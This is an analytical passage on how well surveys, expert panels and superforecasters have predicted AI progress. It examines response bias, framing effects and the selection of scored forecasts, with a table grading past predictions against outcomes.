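Sarma and colleagues say that automating occupations also requires companies to deploy the technology, which would explain why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, so deployment shouldn't affect their answers. More likely, the two questions made respondents think of different things. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for several particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work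 may be more cautious than someone thinking about "tasks". Different people also answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

The gap narrowed from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 56 years in the 2024 one, but it is still far larger than the five-year change in the task median between the last two surveys. Adamczewski merges the answers to both questions and notes that people report the task date far more often. Quoting only 2042 therefore makes researchers seem more confident of early automation than their answers as a whole suggest.

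Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. People give inconsistent answers when asked for the year by which an event is 50% likely and when asked for its probability by a given year, although both questions should produce the same probability curve.

### Who answers, and do they know?

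AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. A low response rate leaves room for a large bias, though it doesn't by itself cause one. Suppose respondents gave a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2042 on average, while the 90% who didn't reply would have given it 30%. The average for everyone would be only 32%.

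The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader argued that this had probably skewed the results, because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The objection is stronger for the questions about risk than for those about dates, but the dates could be skewed too, since people who find AI exciting may be more likely both to reply and to expect rapid progress.

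The survey probably also has too few people from leading AI companies, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. This could make its dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and know which experiments are working. But they also chose to work at these companies, often own shares in them and spend their days with people who made the same choice. Their earlier dates could therefore reflect better information or a shared bias.

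The choice of people matters even more in small surveys. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. METR (2025), which ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes it as a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. In groups that small, replacing one or two people could noticeably change either median.

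Expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting it. AI researchers rarely write down probabilities and check them years later, as superforecasters do. A researcher may also know a great deal about one method but little about hospitals, electricity supplies or how companies buy software. Superforecasters have more practice at forecasting but tend to know less about the technology. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

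Recent results slightly favour the experts. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, AI specialists gave a higher chance than superforecasters did to the result AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also finds that experts have underestimated progress less than superforecasters have over the past 18 months. But in spring 2026, superforecasters' median forecast for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

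### Forecasts and what happened

The table lists some of the best-known forecasts that people can now score, at least provisionally.

| Forecast | Made | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | 1965 | Machines were nowhere near this in 1985 | Far too fast |
| Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | 2016 | Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in 2021 | Too fast |
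| Paid forecasters: best score on the MATH benchmark will be about 13% in June 2022 | 2021 | 50% | Far too slow |
| Tournament: 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (AI specialists) chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Published AI researchers: AI will solve a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | December 2024 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 | Far too slow, if the proof holds |
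| *AI 2027*: AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 | April 2025 | Progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, by its authors' grading | Somewhat too fast |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel: average forecasts well below 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Fourth round of the panel | 53% by the end of 2025 | Far too slow |
| Ajeya Cotra: 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | METR's November trend implies about 67 hours | Probably too slow |

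Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasts for the MATH benchmark when the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected models to reach about 52% in 2025, and a Google model nearly reached that score three years early. In the tournament reported by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 on the Olympiad question, close to the worst possible score of 1, while AI specialists scored 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

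One such miss proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But forecasters have repeatedly made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is the source of the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming contest problems. Todd, who made the 23% forecast, was far more optimistic than the average panellist, yet models had achieved more than twice that score a year before his deadline. He also forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% in September. Epoch's corrections to the benchmark may explain some of that gap.

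Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast also proved too slow, explains her mistake in forecasting time horizons for the end of 2026 in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and assumed roughly two doublings a year, METR's long-run trend, which gave 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the time horizon would be below 40. The trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the trend in 2025 alone would have given 54. By February she thought the true figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

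The panel seems to have reasoned in much the same way. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A doubling every seven months would give almost exactly that figure, while a doubling every four months, closer to the recent pace, would give 6.4 hours. METR reported a horizon of more than three hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

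The same experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would need to double only once every two and a half to three years. Their near-term forecast was cautious, but the later one implies a drastic slowdown in the trend.

Relying on the long-run trend was reasonable at first, because there was little evidence of faster growth and a forecaster who always trusts the latest year will sometimes extrapolate a fluke. Todd says his own early forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. He also admits to projecting linearly, such as expecting a score that has risen from 2% to 4% to reach 6% next, when exponential progress would take it to 8%.

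### Have workplaces lagged behind the forecasts?

Almost all the forecasts that proved too slow were about tests or mathematics, while Simon's and Hinton's were about jobs. This may suggest that AI usually beats forecasts on tests and falls short of them at work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades prominent public predictions, seems to support this. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, only the one about Olympiad gold was a success. The failures were Hinton's remark about radiologists, Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

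Hinton's mistake shows why jobs are harder to forecast than technical capabilities. He was one of the world's leading experts on deep learning, and he was right that it would become very good at reading images. But he also said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, and his expertise didn't cover the rest of their job, which includes talking to other doctors, carrying out procedures and taking responsibility for a diagnosis.

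When the same panels forecast AI's test performance and how much people would use and pay for it, they underestimated both. According to Todd, most members of the institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, whose overall pace was too fast, forecast revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Executives did expect too much from AI in workplaces, and they were also more optimistic than the panels about everything else.

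Use and revenue don't measure how much more work gets done, though. Inc. Russia reports on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research. Of their companies, 69% were using AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not changed their number of employees over three years, and 89% had seen no change in sales per worker. They expected AI to raise productivity 1.4% by 2028.

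Forecasters have not predicted these broader effects too early, because most expected very little. Todd says that he and most others predicted no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about economic growth. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. But a forecast of little change is right in most years, including those just before a large change, so its success so far is weak evidence about the 2030s.

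Panels and surveys have underestimated how fast AI's test scores, use and revenue would grow, but have been roughly right about the wider economy. Company leaders have expected AI to change work sooner than it has, though they have often been off by less than critics suggest. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months has typically taken six to 18 months.

### Are these cases a fair sample?

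People remember forecasts that went badly wrong. The AI Forecast Ledger selects "the loudest public predictions", so its one-in-five success rate measures the reliability of loud predictions. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own. Because benchmark designers favour tasks that models may soon manage, forecasts about new benchmarks are especially likely to look as if they underestimated progress.

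The forecasting errors also overlap, because the Olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and open mathematics problems all draw on the kind of reasoning that developers learned to train from 2024 onwards. Anyone who failed to foresee that advance would have been wrong about all four, so the errors count as fewer than four independent ones.

Reviewing forecasts before their target dates introduces another bias. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions for 2030, of which half turn out too slow and half too fast. By 2026, some of the slow ones can already be proved wrong because the event has happened early, but none of the fast ones can be proved wrong until 2030. A review in 2026 would therefore find only errors that were too slow, even though the full set was balanced. This bias affects the 2054 forecast for open mathematics problems, but not forecasts whose deadlines have passed, such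 as the one for MATH in 2022.

Reviewers can avoid most of these problems by scoring every prediction on a list published in advance. The investor Nathan Benaich does this each year in his State of AI Report. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich judged two of his ten 2025 predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Counting partial successes as half gives 45%, and counting them as failures gives 20%, so even with a complete list, the score depends a good deal on the grader's judgment. The new list ends with "AGI 2027" without defining it, which Lee says will make that prediction very hard to score.

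Long-range forecasts are even scarcer. Simon's was far too early, and so was Moravec's, which compared computers with brains and pointed to about 2010. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would match people. It found that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Many predictions put the event 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The latest AI Impacts median, 18 years after the survey, falls in that range. It could still be right, but the record gives no reason to trust a date that far ahead.

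### What the field still lacks

The review by Sarma and colleagues is the broadest recent assessment of AGI forecasting. Its main criticism is that nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts, because AGI has not arrived under the stricter definitions. Platforms such as Metaculus have good records on short-term, well-specified questions, but forecasters who predict next year's benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting how AI will affect society in 20 years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate, so more discussion may not settle such questions.

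The field also has few independent checks. A single team usually builds each influential model. Sarma and colleagues find that other researchers have not systematically reproduced the results, checked the code for errors or tested different assumptions. Critics such as titotal have done some of this work voluntarily.

Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as one of the more reliable signals because it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and models alike. This seems too generous, because such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately. The forecasters read the same announcements and often one another's work, and they all revise at once when a new AI model impresses them. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

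Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target for the semiconductor industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may likewise attract money and researchers, or persuade a government to slow development. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 is a plan as well as a forecast, so meeting it would be better evidence of OpenAI's planning than of anyone's forecasting skill.

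To build a usable record, Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasts of intermediate milestones and more conditional forecasts, such as how a predicted date would change if investment fell. If a forecaster predicts what agents will be able to do in 12 months, and how that would change her forecast for 2035, others can check the first prediction after a year. If it is wrong, they can see which part of her reasoning failed while there is still time to correct the longer forecast.
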